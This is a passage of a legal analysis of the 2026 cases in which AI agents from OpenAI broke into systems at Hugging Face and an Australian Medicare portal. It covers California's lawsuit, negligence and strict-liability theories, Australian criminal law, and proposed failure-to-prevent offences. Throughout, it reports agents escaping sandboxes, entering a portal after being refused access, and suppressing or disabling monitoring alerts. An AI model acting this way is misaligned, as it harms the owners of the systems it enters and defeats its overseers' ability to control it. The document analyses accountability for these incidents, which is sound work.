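OpenAI has two plausible defences. It could argue that phrases such as "robust monitoring" are too vague to be false, though "constant oversight" is easier to check. It could also argue that posts about research safety contribute to public debate, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. California's Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), holding that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech. Like OpenAI's statements,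 Nike's were about how the company made its product.

### The public-nuisance claim

A public nuisance is a condition that interferes with a right shared by the public and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Typical examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. The state must show that OpenAI's conduct created or contributed to such a condition, and that the interference is substantial and unreasonable. The test for unreasonableness is largely whether the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct.

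According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of "unsafe testing". That wording favors the state, since hardly anyone would defend unsafe testing. OpenAI will probably ask the court to consider the value of testing models with their safeguards off.

The state's harder problem is showing that enough people were affected. The agents entered the systems of a limited number of organisations, and everyone else has so far faced only a risk. The state argues in its complaint that any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. But the paint was already in people's homes,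 whereas most of the harm in the OpenAI case is predicted. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend nuisance law to the marketing of opioids.

Earlier nuisance suits against OpenAI offer little guidance. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* describes the state's claim that ChatGPT is a defective product and a public nuisance, but the claim concerns harm to ChatGPT's users. Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI* (2025) summarises a suit by a Hawaii resident who asked a federal court to bar OpenAI's products from the state until the company added safety measures. The court found that he lacked standing, the personal stake a private person needs to sue in federal court, but let him amend the nuisance claim. California's attorney general does not face that obstacle, because state law authorises him to act for the public.

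OpenAI may also say that it has already fixed the problem, so a court has nothing left to stop. The complaint anticipates this argument. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites research OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

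### What a court could order

The state wants an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. It also wants civil penalties, the return of money or property obtained through unfair competition, and disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. NPR reports that the state is seeking "monetary damages", but the complaint's title does not mention damages, and civil penalties go to the government. A win for California would therefore probably not compensate Hugging Face for its losses.

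*California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) puts the forced change in business practices ahead of the penalties, and that change is likely to matter more. A judge could require live monitoring of every test by people with the authority to stop it. The order would have to be specific enough for OpenAI to know when it was violating it, so "use adequate safeguards" would be too vague. Intentionally violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law can cost up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A court can also punish disobedience as contempt.

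Disgorgement is harder to predict. OpenAI earned nothing directly from the tests, so the state would have to link them, or OpenAI's statements about them, to profits made elsewhere. For example, the state could try to show that customers bought subscriptions because they believed the safety claims.

### How the penalty depends on the count

The complaint asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation proven at trial. If the court counts each of the 80 losses of control as one violation and holds both defendants liable for all of them, the total is 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in under 11 minutes.

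The total changes enormously if the court counts misleading statements instead. The best-known example is *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, which concerned pelvic mesh, a surgical implant for women, sold by the company's subsidiary Ethicon. The trial court found that Ethicon had wilfully circulated instructions and marketing that hid or played down the health risks. *Cal. retains over $300 million in civil penalties against J&J on appeal* (Tushnet, 2022) reports 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, at $1,250 each, for a total of nearly $344 million.

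| How the court might count | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control OpenAI is said to have admitted | 80 × $2,500 × 2 | $400,000 |
| 20 misleading posts, each counted once (hypothetical) | 20 × $2,500 × 2 | $100,000 |
| 100,000 people who received a misleading statement (hypothetical) | 100,000 × $2,500 × 2 | $500 million |
| The number of unfair-competition violations in the mesh case | 153,351 × $2,500 × 2 | About $767 million |

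The last two totals are only possibilities. The $2,500 is a maximum, and the court in the mesh case imposed half of it. A judge must also consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and what the defendant can afford. The complaint's first page cites the Unfair Competition Law but not the False Advertising Law, which accounted for almost half of the violations in the mesh case.

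An appeals court cut the amount Johnson & Johnson owed by about $42 million, to $302 million, as Associated Press' *Appeals court* (2022) reported. According to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the court struck out the penalties for sales visits, sponsored meals and health fairs because the state had not proved that what the company's representatives said aloud was likely to deceive doctors. It upheld the penalties for written material. This helps California, because OpenAI made many of its safety claims in writing.

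The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, disputed the method of counting in the mesh appeal. It argued that courts should count the consumers a company advertised to, not the communications. That method would reduce the penalty for sending one doctor 20 brochures, but it could multiply the penalty for a blog post with a million readers a million times. OpenAI might well prefer that courts count communications.

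### Is OpenAI being singled out?

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out for an industry-wide problem. He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

Other developers have had similar break-ins, but that is a weak legal defence. Courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, though they are not bound by it. In the American case of the *T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court still found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI developers may be similarly slow. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking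 spree*, reports testimony to Congress from groups including METR that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

OpenAI may not remain the only developer California sues. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic. A fairer complaint would be that the number 80 comes from OpenAI's own reporting, so a competitor that searched its records less carefully would report a smaller number.

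### Other official inquiries

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI in August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight". Alabama had earlier joined other states in a letter to OpenAI. The signatories believed the company had failed to test its technology responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. Destroying evidence after receiving such a request can bring separate penalties.

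An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI the same month over the Hugging Face breach. He can demand explanations and embarrass the company, but he cannot fine it.

### What a victim would have to prove in negligence

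A company that wants compensation has to bring its own claim, most obviously for negligence. It must show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss the law allows it to recover.

Whether a developer owes a duty of care depends heavily on whether the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI had no contract with most of the organisations its agents might reach, but a duty doesn't require one. A driver, for example, owes a duty to pedestrians she has never met. OpenAI tested hacking agents on machines that turned out to be able to reach strangers' systems. It had also been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to California's complaint, so it would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

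To decide whether a company breached its duty of care, American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of the harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L, or B < P × L. Suppose that on 7 July it would have cost OpenAI $1 million to postpone its cyber tests for two weeks, and that a careful engineer would have seen a 10% chance of another escape causing $20 million of damage. The expected loss is $2 million, so restarting would have been negligent. These numbers are invented, and courts rarely have real ones, but the formula shows that the warnings before July matter so much because each one raises P.

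The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence of what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards". A claimant's lawyer would quote that. But the lawyer could not use the stronger safeguards that OpenAI added afterward as proof of negligence, because California's rules of evidence exclude later repairs for that purpose. Without that rule, a company would have a reason to delay fixing a flaw until after the trial.

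A claimant doesn't always have to explain how the model reached its decisions. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts "need not always pierce the black box to assign liability". She said that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the circumstances. The comparison works for an agent that escapes from a test, but less well if OpenAI can show that a careful developer would have missed the same flaw.

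On causation, OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face or its users share the blame, because the agents used login credentials that the users had left exposed. Under California's comparative-fault rule, this would reduce the award without defeating the claim. If a jury assigned 20% of the fault to Hugging Face, the company would recover $4 million of a $5 million loss.

### The bar on purely economic loss

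Loss may be the hardest element to prove. Courts generally refuse to award damages in negligence for purely economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury to a person or damage to property. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to a gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles. Thousands of residents moved out during the leak, and local businesses lost customers. The court held that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company in negligence, partly because it saw no workable way to limit who could claim for such losses.

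A break-in at a platform like Hugging Face could cause the same kind of chain of losses. If the site had gone offline for a week, thousands of companies that download models from it might have lost revenue, and most would probably have had no claim. Hugging Face itself has a stronger but still uncertain claim. It had to investigate the intrusion, replace credentials and secure its systems, and it could argue that agents that ran code on its servers had interfered with its property. OpenAI could answer that copying data and using a server did not damage the hardware. Courts have disagreed about when damage to data counts as damage to property.

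Other claims avoid part of this problem but have other problems. Trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone's movable property, can cover computers, but California's Supreme Court held in 2003 that the interference must harm the computer or impair how it works. Trespass to chattels is also an intentional tort, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), and no person at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in.

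### Is testing dangerous models "abnormally dangerous"?

Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove breach. The rule comes from the English case *Rylands v Fletcher*, in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The courts held in the 1860s that someone who keeps a dangerous thing on his land must pay for "the natural consequence of its escape", even if he was not negligent. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) compares the July incident to this case, but notes that English law has since confined the rule to isolated escapes from land, which makes it a poor fit for agents travelling over a network.

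American courts developed the idea into strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. A judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity qualifies by weighing six factors listed in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that California courts follow on this point.

| Factor | For strict liability | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A high risk of some harm | OpenAI reportedly lost control over 80 times | Known damage has been limited |
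| Likelihood that the harm will be great | The same skills could disable a hospital network | The July attack exposed little customer data |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Agents can find flaws that nobody knew about | The state says proper safeguards would have prevented the attack |
| The activity is uncommon | Few companies can train and test such models | Security testing is routine in the software industry |
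| The location is unsuitable | The test machines had a route to the internet | A data centre is a normal place for such work |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Strangers bear a risk they never accepted | The tests show which safeguards a model needs |

Much of the argument depends on the third factor, because strict liability exists for activities that remain dangerous even when everyone is careful. The more convincingly a claimant shows that OpenAI ignored obvious warnings, the more the case looks like ordinary negligence. A claimant can plead both theories as alternatives, but the evidence for one weakens the other. The later Restatement (Third) makes strict liability even harder to establish, because it requires a highly significant risk of *physical* harm that remains even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The theft of a dataset does not qualify, though a risk to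 hospital equipment might.

Weil's case for strict liability is mainly economic. In the AXRP interview, he says that training and deploying advanced AI creates externalities, meaning harms to people who have no deal with the developer. A company that does not pay for these harms will take too many risks. Negligence law fixes only part of this, because a court usually asks whether the company omitted a particular precaution, and seldom whether it should have trained or tested the model at all. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it omitted a precaution, so it has a reason to consider both questions. Weil accepts that treating software development as abnormally dangerous would extend existing law considerably. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes his proposal as also including compulsory insurance and punitive damages.

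The July incident gave the idea new supporters. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, conceded that the stolen data was "fairly benign" but thought it easy to imagine worse. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, proposed a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable by statute. Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury, and developers could not force them into private arbitration or rely on liability waivers.

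One objection to strict liability is that a developer captures only part of the value its models create, while users and the wider public get the rest. If it must pay for all the harm, it may abandon projects that would do more good than damage. In a *Yale Journal on Regulation* article comparing negligence with strict liability for AI, Ramakrishnan discusses these externalised benefits and the information each rule produces. A negligence trial has the advantage of forcing a public examination of what the company did wrong, whereas a claimant can win under strict liability without one.

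The objection about benefits is more persuasive for AI development in general than for a test with safeguards removed. OpenAI chose the conditions of its test and could have changed them, and it was better placed than any outsider to know the risk. A court would almost certainly refuse to declare all AI development abnormally dangerous. A narrower claim about tests of hacking ability with the safeguards off has a better chance, but probably still a poor one as long as a judge can reach the same result more easily through negligence.

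### What Hugging Face asked for instead

Hugging Face first responded publicly by making two requests of OpenAI. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to publish the traces of the agents involved (the full record of their actions) so that researchers could study them, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences. By 27 July OpenAI had agreed to neither.

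OpenAI partly met the aim of the first request a month later, when it published its technical report and METR published its own investigation. But both documents were analyses, and Delangue had asked for records that anyone could check.

The second request looks more like a contribution to the public than compensation, because the computing power would go to the community's defenders, not toward Hugging Face's own bills. A court would be unlikely to order anything like this in a negligence case, where damages are based on the claimant's proven loss. If Hugging Face spent, say, $5 million on its response, it could expect to recover roughly that much at most, after years of litigation and with the economic-loss rule against it. Asking in public cost almost nothing, but OpenAI was free to refuse, and Hugging Face's strongest legal claim was worth a small fraction of what it had requested.

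## Can anyone be prosecuted when a company's AI agent breaks into a computer system?

A civil suit can make a company pay or change its conduct. A criminal conviction also declares the company guilty of a crime, so prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. They often can when the hacker is human. In the Children's Court of Victoria case *CDPP v TK* (2018), for example, a young person pleaded guilty to charges over unauthorised access to a large American corporation's network. No prosecutor is publicly known to have charged anyone over the AI break-ins of 2026, mainly because computer-crime laws punish people who meant to get in, and nobody at the developers seems to have meant that.

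### Intent under the American statute

The main US computer-crime law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information. Other offences require intent to defraud, or knowingly sending code to cause damage. No court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

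They think recklessness offers prosecutors a way around the problem. One clause of the CFAA covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". A company that disabled a hacking model's safeguards, told it to exploit flaws and left it a route to the internet may have disregarded a known risk. That is a fair argument about the Hugging Face incident, but recklessness in this clause applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The clause therefore doesn't help a prosecutor who cannot show that anyone meant the agents to enter Hugging Face.

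The alert's two precedents have the same weakness. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers and did damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused unintended damage. In both cases a person meant the software to enter other people's machines and only the damage was unexpected, whereas at OpenAI the entry itself was unexpected.

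President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order may make prosecutors more willing to bring a case, but it doesn't change what they have to prove. Above the Law, a legal news site, wrote that OpenAI and the people running it had "a very good case that they are not criminally responsible".

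Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards, including who approved it, because a written risk analysis can rebut a charge of recklessness. But if the company does nothing about the risks it identified, the analysis can support the charge instead, because a memo listing the ways an agent might escape proves that its readers knew of the risk. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* raises the possibility of criminal recklessness because OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting this kind of behaviour.

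### The Medicare portal case

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government agency's website during a task that had nothing to do with hacking. In June 2026 OpenAI gave the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, the task of finding information online about public spending on medicine. One of the sites it visited was a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, which an agency called Services Australia runs. The agent broke into the portal after the site blocked its access to some information.

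The agent reached public and non-public files, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence". The agent had internet access because its task required it, so the barrier that failed was the expectation that it would stop when it was refused access.

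The government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises these messages and is the source of most of the dates below. Some reports date the break-in to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
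| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and notifies the national cyber security centre | 88 |
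| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", a search it began after the attack on Hugging Face. In the cases described earlier, most of the delay came before the developer noticed the incident. Here OpenAI also knew about the incident for at least 29 days before disclosing it. It attributed that delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, during those weeks, on a trip to California in early September. The government received the email about a week later.

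Albanese objected to the delay and to the choice of a public inbox. OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). The government also took nine days to pass the news from the inbox to the prime minister's office.

Marles said that the agent had used three other government websites as a member of the public might, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). Later evidence doesn't quite fit this official statement. In Information Age's timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which owned one of the three websites, shortly before it entered the Medicare portal.

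### Applying Australian law to the break-in

Two offences in Australia's Criminal Code come closest to these facts, and they are the same two to which the young hacker pleaded guilty. Section 477.2 covers unauthorised modification of data to cause impairment. The agent did add a file to the server, but a small test file is unlikely to have impaired anything. Section 478.1 covers unauthorised access to restricted data, meaning data behind some form of access control, and is a better fit. A prosecutor would have to prove four things:

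- Unauthorised access to restricted data took place. This looks easy to prove, because the portal refused the agent and the agent got in anyway.
- A person caused the access. Under the Code it is enough that someone's conduct substantially contributed to it, and somebody at OpenAI gave the agent its task and started the run.
- That person intended the access. Nothing public suggests this, since the task was to research medical spending.
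- That person knew the access was unauthorised. OpenAI's security team knew by 12 August, but later knowledge does not turn an earlier act into a crime.

The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, in *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, also says intention is the difficulty when a model acts of its own accord. It adds that the evidence may be in another country, which slows an investigation and raises questions about which courts have jurisdiction.

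The Code defines intention a little more widely than everyday usage does, because people also intend a result if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Suppose an engineer had read in the developer's logs that a certain test led to a break-in almost every time, and then ran it again. A prosecutor could argue that the engineer intended the next break-in, even if the engineer hoped it wouldn't happen. One break-in found among billions of runs would fall far short of this standard.

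### Ways to attribute the break-in to the company

Companies, like people, can commit crimes. The University of Nottingham's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons* reproduces the Australian rule that the Criminal Code applies to companies as it does to individuals, with some modifications. A court can convict a company even of an offence that carries imprisonment, and fine it instead. The difficulty for prosecutors is connecting the company to both the act and the guilty state of mind.

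Global Compliance News' *Corporate liability Australia* explains that the Code treats an act as a company's own if an employee, agent or officer did it within their authority. In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for another. An AI agent is software, so its acts do not count as OpenAI's in the way a sales representative's would. A prosecutor would have to rely on the employee who launched the agent, and that employee apparently intended no break-in. The same problem arises in American law, which makes a company liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, but still requires that an employee commit one.

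Australian law also allows a company to be prosecuted on the basis of its corporate culture, which most countries' laws do not. A prosecutor can try to show that attitudes or practices within the company encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture of obeying the law. Against OpenAI, a prosecutor could argue that the company gave agents without the usual safeguards access to the internet and checked what they had done only weeks later. But Parliament designed the rule for companies whose managers ignore employees' crimes. If no employee had the state of mind that section 478.1 requires, it is unclear what offence the company would have tolerated.

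It is also hard to establish a company's intent by combining what different employees knew. Australia's Code lets a court combine the conduct of many employees to find a company *negligent*, even if no single employee was. That rule would fit a case where one team at a developer saw the warnings and another ran the tests. But the computer offences require intention and knowledge, so combined carelessness is not enough. In a 2024 consumer-protection case, members of Australia's High Court supported inferring a company's intentions from the systems it operates. That approach might help prosecute a developer that kept using an AI system after it had repeatedly broken into strangers' computers, but it would be hard to apply to a first incident.

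Parliament could remove these obstacles by changing the attribution rules. *Part 2.5 Corporate criminal responsibility*, a guide for practitioners from the Attorney-General's Department, notes that special provisions already replace the general rules for some offences.

### Why the police opened no investigation

The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news article that its publisher compiled partly with AI. This explanation leaves open whether there was a crime to investigate. It is also somewhat circular, because the victim was a government agency and the government could have made the report itself. In September, Albanese had said that the government's inquiry would consider whether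 to refer the matter to the police.

Marles had said that the rapid review would examine what it means to gain unauthorised access "albeit in an unintended way". On 10 November the government published the review's recommendations but not the full report, so any finding on whether OpenAI broke the law stayed private. HeadTopics states that the agent broke no current law, but doesn't attribute that to the review. When a journalist asked Albanese that day whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

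### What the Australian review recommended

The government accepted all 18 recommendations. Some concern its own agencies, which will get clearer rules on when to pass an incident up the chain. Four bear directly on developers' accountability:

- Developers would have to report misaligned AI behaviour, AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents within a fixed time.
- A new AI safety regulator could penalise companies that break the rules.
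- Companies that report on time would get some protection from penalties.
- Agencies would "consider options to reform the criminal law to improve AI safety", including penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a failure-to-prevent offence.

The reporting duty is much broader than California's. The Medicare break-in would probably not qualify as a critical safety incident under SB 53, because it caused no death, injury or large loss, but it was plainly misaligned behaviour. A 72-hour limit like New York's would have brought OpenAI's notice forward from 10 September to about 15 August. But a developer with billions of runs to search could swamp the regulator with reports of small deviations, a concern that also lay behind California's narrow threshold. Parliament will therefore need to specify which deviations must be reported.

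The planned regulator could also penalise a company for refusing an independent check of its models by the AI Safety Institute, a government body. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists these checks among six new standards, along with security controls at every stage of development and the publication of a safety framework.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a mandatory reporting law, according to the Czech news article *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* (Computertrends). For now, companies decide whether to disclose such incidents in Australia. The government plans to introduce its legislation in 2027. *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that, as of 20 November, the government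 had set no penalty amounts and changed no criminal law. The only recommendation it has accepted on criminal law is to consider options, so it could accept all 18 recommendations and still never create the offence.

### How a failure-to-prevent offence works

A failure-to-prevent offence is a crime that a company commits by lacking reasonable procedures to stop a wrong done on its behalf. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 is the best-known model. Before the Act, prosecutors generally had to prove that someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" had taken part in the bribery, which is very difficult in a large firm. Under the Act, a company is guilty if an employee, agent or other person acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, even if no manager knew. The company can avoid conviction by proving it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

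Since September 2025, large organisations in Britain have faced a similar offence for fraud. A company has a defence if it had reasonable procedures, or if it was reasonable in the circumstances to have none. Under government guidance, these procedures include assessing risks, training staff and checking that the controls work. Australia adopted the model for foreign bribery in 2024 and placed the offence in Division 70 of its Criminal Code. Legal 500's *Bribery & Corruption* (2026) lists the offence of bribing foreign public officials under the same division.

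A company that raises this defence can lose. In 2018 a British jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment contractor with about 30 employees, over bribes that its managing director had paid, even though the company had reported itself. Skansen argued that a small firm did not need elaborate anti-bribery policies, but the jury disagreed.

Copying the British wording would not work for AI, because both British offences require another person to have committed bribery or fraud with the necessary intent. An AI agent cannot commit a crime, so there would be no crime for the company to have failed to prevent. The Australian proposal avoids this problem by referring to a model's "harmful conduct".

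| | UK bribery offence | UK fraud offence | Australian AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct the company must prevent | Bribery | Fraud | "Harmful conduct" |
| Who engages in it | A person acting for the company | A person acting for the company | An AI model that the company is responsible for developing |
| Company's precautions | Adequate procedures | Reasonable procedures | Reasonable steps |
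| Who must prove them | The company | The company | Undecided |

The burden of proof, in the last row, could decide many cases. The recommendation makes the failure to take reasonable steps part of the offence, so the prosecution would normally have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, whereas in Britain the company has to prove its precautions on the balance of probabilities. Putting the burden on the company makes more sense for AI, because the developer has the logs and knows which safeguards it switched off. A drafter would also have to decide who is liable when a customer runs the agent, because under the recommendation's wording the developer might answer for a break-in that the customer's instructions caused.

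### The proposed offence and the Medicare facts

OpenAI developed the model, so a prosecutor would have to prove both harm and a lack of reasonable steps. Harm is doubtful, since Albanese called the direct implications minor and Marles said that the information was aggregated and later became public. The break-in would count as harm if the law treated unauthorised entry as harmful in itself, as trespass law does. If the law required damage or loss, the offence probably would not cover the break-in that prompted it.

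The best argument that OpenAI failed to take reasonable steps is that safeguards were missing. Its reason for removing them in its July tests does not apply to a question about medical spending. OpenAI claims that its commercial guardrails would have flagged the July activity. If so, similar ones might have stopped the agent in June at very little cost. OpenAI could answer that the task was harmless and that no research agent was known to have broken into a government website before. I think the argument about safeguards is stronger, though a jury might well acquit over the first such incident, which would be much easier to defend than a second.

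The 29-day delay before OpenAI's email would not affect the charge, because the break-in was long over. Any penalty for the delay would come under the reporting duty.

### Arguments over punishment without intent

Under current law, a developer that watches its agents less closely is safer from prosecution, because its employees will know less. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but not an ordinary lack of curiosity. The most convincing argument for a failure-to-prevent offence is that it reverses this incentive, since monitoring becomes part of the company's defence. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, made a similar point when he said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

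The defence of reasonable steps answers much of the traditional objection, that a conviction expresses blame which a company that meant no harm does not deserve, because a careful company goes free. A better objection is that nobody yet knows what reasonable steps are. Banks have had decades to learn how to prevent bribery, while developers were still discovering in 2026 what their agents would do. A company should be able to find out what the law requires before a court convicts it. Britain published guidance on its fraud offence about ten months before the offence took effect, and Australia could do something similar.

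The offence could also discourage companies from reporting, because an honest report may become evidence in a prosecution, as Skansen's did. The planned protection for companies that report on time would need to cover criminal charges as well as the regulator's penalties.

Civil penalties would bring some of the same pressure without a criminal conviction. In 2025 the Federal Court of Australia penalised a company that had failed to give the privacy regulator the required statement about a data breach, even though its contraventions were not deliberate. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, so a regulator could act in more cases. But a rich company may treat the penalty as a business expense.

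Australian law already has a compromise between requiring intent and punishing failure to prevent alone. Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (2026), a regulator can notify a hosting service that it is hosting abhorrent violent material. If the service is later prosecuted for failing to remove the material, the court presumes it was reckless unless it can point to evidence suggesting otherwise. Parliament could write a similar rule for AI. A developer would receive a formal warning, and perhaps a civil penalty, after a first break-in. If it ran the same kind of agent again without fixing the problem and was prosecuted, the court would presume it was reckless unless it could point to evidence suggesting otherwise.

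Any of these laws would be hard to enforce against a company whose staff, computers and records are in California. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the supply chain for frontier AI, partly by attracting the data centres that train models. Developers would then have buildings and staff in Australia, where the regulator could act against them. But Australia would also lose more if it prosecuted one developer and the others moved their data centres elsewhere.

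## What consequences do AI developers impose on themselves?

The fastest consequences in 2026 were those developers imposed on themselves. OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models, and Anthropic suspended some tests and training. A developer can pause its own work within hours, without waiting for a court or legislature, but it also decides how long the pause lasts and whether to disclose it.

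### OpenAI's August pause

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon reopened a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the rest of the work case by case. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 18 August, describes these measures. It also discloses that the company paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for actions that succeed) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

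The pause was partly a response to the lapse and partly a response to early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own policy. OpenAI did not name the person or committee that ordered the pause, or any outsider who had confirmed it.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said the computing power for investigating the hack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the low estimate is four times the maximum fine for a single violation of California's SB 53. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work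 on security. This spending is for repairs that give OpenAI safer systems, but it probably also gives managers a stronger reason to avoid the next lapse than any fine so far.

### The September pause and the quiet restart

On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to reach a chatbot on the public internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not announce the restart until 23 October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. For the 22 days in between, the public had reason to think training was still paused.

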